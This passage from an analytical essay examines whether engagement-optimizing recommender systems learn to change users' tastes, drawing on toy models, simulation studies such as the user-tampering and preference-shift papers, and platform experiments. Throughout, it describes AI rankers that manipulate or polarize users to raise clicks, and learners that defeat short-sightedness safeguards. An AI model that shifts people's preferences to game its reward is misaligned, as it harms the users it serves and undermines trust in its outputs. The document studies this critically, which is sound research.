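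Freitas-Groff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences, but doubts that today's recommenders do. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be indistinguishable from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed several widely read arguments against recommenders and found them unconvincing. He thinks the central concern about advanced AI is that it will deliberately make plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. A commenter replied that companies have an incentive to spend billions on systems that keep people on their sites. Shah answered that this was a good reason to raise the hypothesis, but not enough to conclude that it was likely.

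Shah's point about planning weakens the comparison with advanced AI more than it weakens the claim about recommenders. Trial and error can find a strategy that gets more clicks even if nothing in the system represents that strategy as a plan.

### Three ways to get more clicks

A recommender can increase clicks through three mechanisms:

- **Matching existing tastes.** A gardener sees more gardening videos.
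- **Exploiting impulses.** A user can't resist replying to an insult and later regrets it, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.
- **Changing tastes.** A user with no interest in conspiracy theories sees several videos about them and comes to want more.

Russell's argument is about changes in users' tastes. Matching and exploitation can also do harm, but they make the next click more likely, so even the simplest ranker will favour them. Changing someone's tastes usually means showing them something they don't yet want, which gets fewer clicks now in return for more later.

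It's often impossible to tell from click records alone whether a user's tastes have changed or they have just discovered something that suits the tastes they already had. Freitas-Groff points out that a recommender may introduce someone to a YouTube channel whose other videos they then watch regularly. Their viewing has changed, but they may have wanted such a channel all along.

A user can be predictable without being engaged. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but useless to a ranker that maximizes clicks. Predictable tastes raise engagement only if the ranker can satisfy them. If a user clicks on half of all political videos with no clear pattern, the ranker can't get a click rate above 50%. If the same user comes to click on 80% of far-right videos and nothing else, the ranker can reach 80% by showing only those.

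### When changing tastes pays

Imagine that a user clicks on a moderate item with probability 0.5 every time. The user clicks on an extreme item with probability 0.4 the first time and 0.8 afterwards, because seeing it once changes their taste. The ranker makes two recommendations:

| First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moderate | Extreme | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
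| Extreme | Moderate | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Extreme | Extreme | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A ranker that maximizes the next click starts with the moderate item, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. One that maximizes the total over two clicks starts with the extreme item. If the second click counts for only a fraction γ of the first, the extreme item wins when:

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

This holds whenever γ is greater than one third, so even a ranker that heavily discounts the future would choose the extreme item here.

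The result depends on the extreme item changing the user's taste by a large amount. If the item raised later clicks only to 0.505, the ranker would lose 0.1 clicks at the start and gain 0.005 on each later recommendation, so it would need more than 20 later recommendations to gain clicks overall.

Freitas-Groff's objection about noise is serious for effects of this size, but it doesn't rule them out. A conventional statistical test needs about 160,000 users in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 50.5%, and large platforms have far more than that. It is much harder for a ranker to identify which of the hundreds of items a person saw last month made them click today.

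A recommender can also change users' tastes without being rewarded for doing so. If the user's initial probability of clicking the extreme item were 0.6, a ranker optimized only for the next click would still choose it, and the later change in taste would be a by-product. Evidence that recommendations change people's tastes is therefore not enough to confirm Russell's account of why it happens.

### Short-sighted rankers and longer tests

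A company can favour long-run effects even if its rankers optimize only for the next click. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two versions and keeps the one that performs better. Suppose version A shows the moderate item and version B, because of a quirk in its training, shows the extreme one. If the company counts only first clicks, it keeps A, which gets 0.5 clicks per user to B's 0.4. If it keeps each user on the same version for two visits and counts all the clicks, it keeps B, which gets 1.2 clicks per user to A's 1.0.

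Retraining can make a temporary change in users' taste last, even though it doesn't reward the ranker for causing that change. Once users have seen the extreme item, on this platform or elsewhere, they click on it 80% of the time. A short-sighted ranker retrained on those clicks will start showing it to them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how an outer selection process affects short-sighted learners. In one test, cooperating lowered a learner's immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that optimizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did.

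The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, although each was still supposed to optimize only the current reward. One reason is that learners that happened to cooperate had better scores by the time the researchers compared them, much like version B in the A/B test.

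Krueger and colleagues applied the same procedure to a simulated news recommender. With the outer selection, the recommender became accurate more quickly, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed, because people who saw articles that didn't interest them became less likely to return. A recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by driving away the people it predicts badly, even if no one's interests change.

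The simulation can't show that real users would change, because the researchers built the changes in. They assumed, for example, that showing someone an article always increases their interest in its topic. The simulation does show that making each ranker short-sighted may not be enough of a safeguard. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

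### Simulations of long-term rankers

Other researchers have simulated recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between a system that could learn to influence users for reward and one that does. The paper defines a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if its choices differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

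Their simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

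The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user. It spent roughly the first quarter testing left-wing users' tastes with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not get more clicks from the centrist user by changing their tastes, so it mostly showed that user centrist articles.

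This example clearly illustrates the mechanism Russell describes, but it assumes that opposing views push people away. It also differs from a rabbit hole, because the recommender polarizes people by showing them their opponents' articles before giving them more from their own side.

A much simpler recommender earned a similar number of clicks by choosing at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever source had drawn the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system learned to polarize users even though doing so brought few extra clicks. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by preventing this behaviour.

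*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term rankers using simulated users. These users gradually adopted preferences that the available content could satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users toward those preferences.

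The researchers scored each recommender by users' engagement, then scored the same choices by the users' original preferences and by the preferences the users would have developed with random recommendations. They used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

| | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with a penalty for changing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
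| Value by original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranker got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users chose had almost no value by their original preferences. The short-sighted ranker moved preferences in the same direction, though less far. A penalty for changing preferences largely solved the problem, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the short-sighted ranker's level. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

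The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation to give a long-term ranker an incentive to manipulate preferences. They also write that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured", a much more cautious claim than Russell's in *Human Compatible*.

Users may also resist having their opinions changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) criticizes earlier models for assuming that people passively consume everything a platform recommends. It models users who consume less when they notice their opinions drifting, which lets them return toward their original views. If people do this, a platform that changes their tastes may gain less engagement than expected.

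It is also hard to define which changes in taste a system should avoid causing. A person who learns to enjoy jazz may be glad of it, but so may a person who joins an extremist movement, so approval after the fact does not distinguish the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count, such as those a person held before the change or those held after it. Each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

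### Reinforcement learning in real recommenders

Most commercial recommenders appear to optimize over shorter periods than the simulated ones. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that companies typically optimize for immediate feedback such as clicks. Even some systems that use reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, are trained to match an existing ranking model instead of maximizing long-term reward.

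Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work for the Russian company VK, trained a music recommender that does look ahead. It counts likes and listening time over a whole session of recommended tracks, giving each track 10% less weight than the one before. A like ten tracks later is therefore worth about 35% of an immediate one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The researchers tested the system on recorded data, not live users. A session also gives it little time to change someone's musical taste, let alone their politics.

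YouTube has tested reinforcement learning on live users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the experiments behind Reinforce, the system that Minmin Chen described in a conference talk. The most successful change increased viewing time by 0.85% but slightly reduced the number of videos watched. Another raised the number of videos watched by 0.53% without significantly changing viewing time. The engineers also limited how much the system could learn from any one unusual example, which kept it stable but made its estimates less accurate.

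These results show that the type of algorithm that worries Russell increased engagement on YouTube, but they don't show how. A gain of less than 1% could come from better matching, more variety, or small changes in taste, and the published figures don't measure what users wanted before and after.

### A test of retraining on real users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* provides the best recent evidence about retraining, from a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. In spring 2022 the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of this group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

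The campaign lasted about a week, but eight weeks later the first group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The share of gaming videos in their feeds was also about 4% higher than in the comparison group's, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the shares of news and military videos fell. The researchers conclude that people's reactions to the celebrity videos gave the recommender new information about their tastes, which it kept using after the campaign.

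This supports the claim that a brief change can have lasting effects through retraining, even in a system nobody designed to keep people awake. The evidence is weaker that the recommender changed what people wanted. The researchers think it found an existing demand for entertainment, and they point out that a simple persuasion effect should have faded once the reminders stopped. But they didn't survey users about their tastes, and a few extra late nights may also have created a habit.

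The researchers estimate that during the campaign week, late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one clip of under 30 seconds, even with help from the recommender, so the result needs replication.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X comes closer to testing a change in beliefs, because the ranked feed changed some political opinions within seven weeks. But they didn't test whether those changes made people more profitable for X, or whether X's ranker had learned to cause them because of that profit.

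### The premises the argument needs

Russell's conclusion depends on several separate premises, and evidence for one often says little about the others.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Recommendations change what people want or believe | Randomized experiments with surveys before and after |
| The changed users are more engaged or easier to serve | Platform records that follow the same people as their views change |
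| The ranker, or the process that selects it, counts these later gains | Code, company documents and details of A/B tests |
| Training finds the strategy despite the noise | Experiments that assign users at random to short-sighted and long-term rankers |
| The most profitable changes are toward extremes | Audits, counterfactual bots and panel studies, combined with measures of belief |
| The resulting harm is large | Data on whole populations and on rare outcomes such as violence |
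| Nobody intended the harm | Internal records of what staff knew and decided |

The premise that extreme users are more predictable deserves more attention than it has received. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) cites evidence that strongly partisan people are more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side. In one study, visitors to sites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to read *The New York Times* in the same month.

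Such people may still be predictable if they reliably click on articles they expect to hate. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that they also like and share more, which may make them more valuable. But higher activity is a different advantage from the predictability in Russell's argument.

Stray and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They find some evidence for each link, although the effects are often small and depend on the setting. Studies have measured the links in such different ways that their results don't together provide evidence for the whole loop. Even if the loop exists, it may soon level off, because people have limited time and also listen to friends and family.

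The case for blind optimization is strongest for the period before Facebook understood the problem. Its staff warned executives about divisive content, and the company adopted only some of the changes they proposed. Harm that a company knows about and tolerates may still be unintended, but it is no longer unnoticed.

A more modest argument, which needs fewer premises, is that ranking could do great harm by giving committed extremists more of what they already want, by exploiting anger, or by encouraging creators to make angrier posts. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click could do all of this, even if it never learned to change anyone's tastes. Anyone making this argument still has to show that the harm is large and that ranking caused it.
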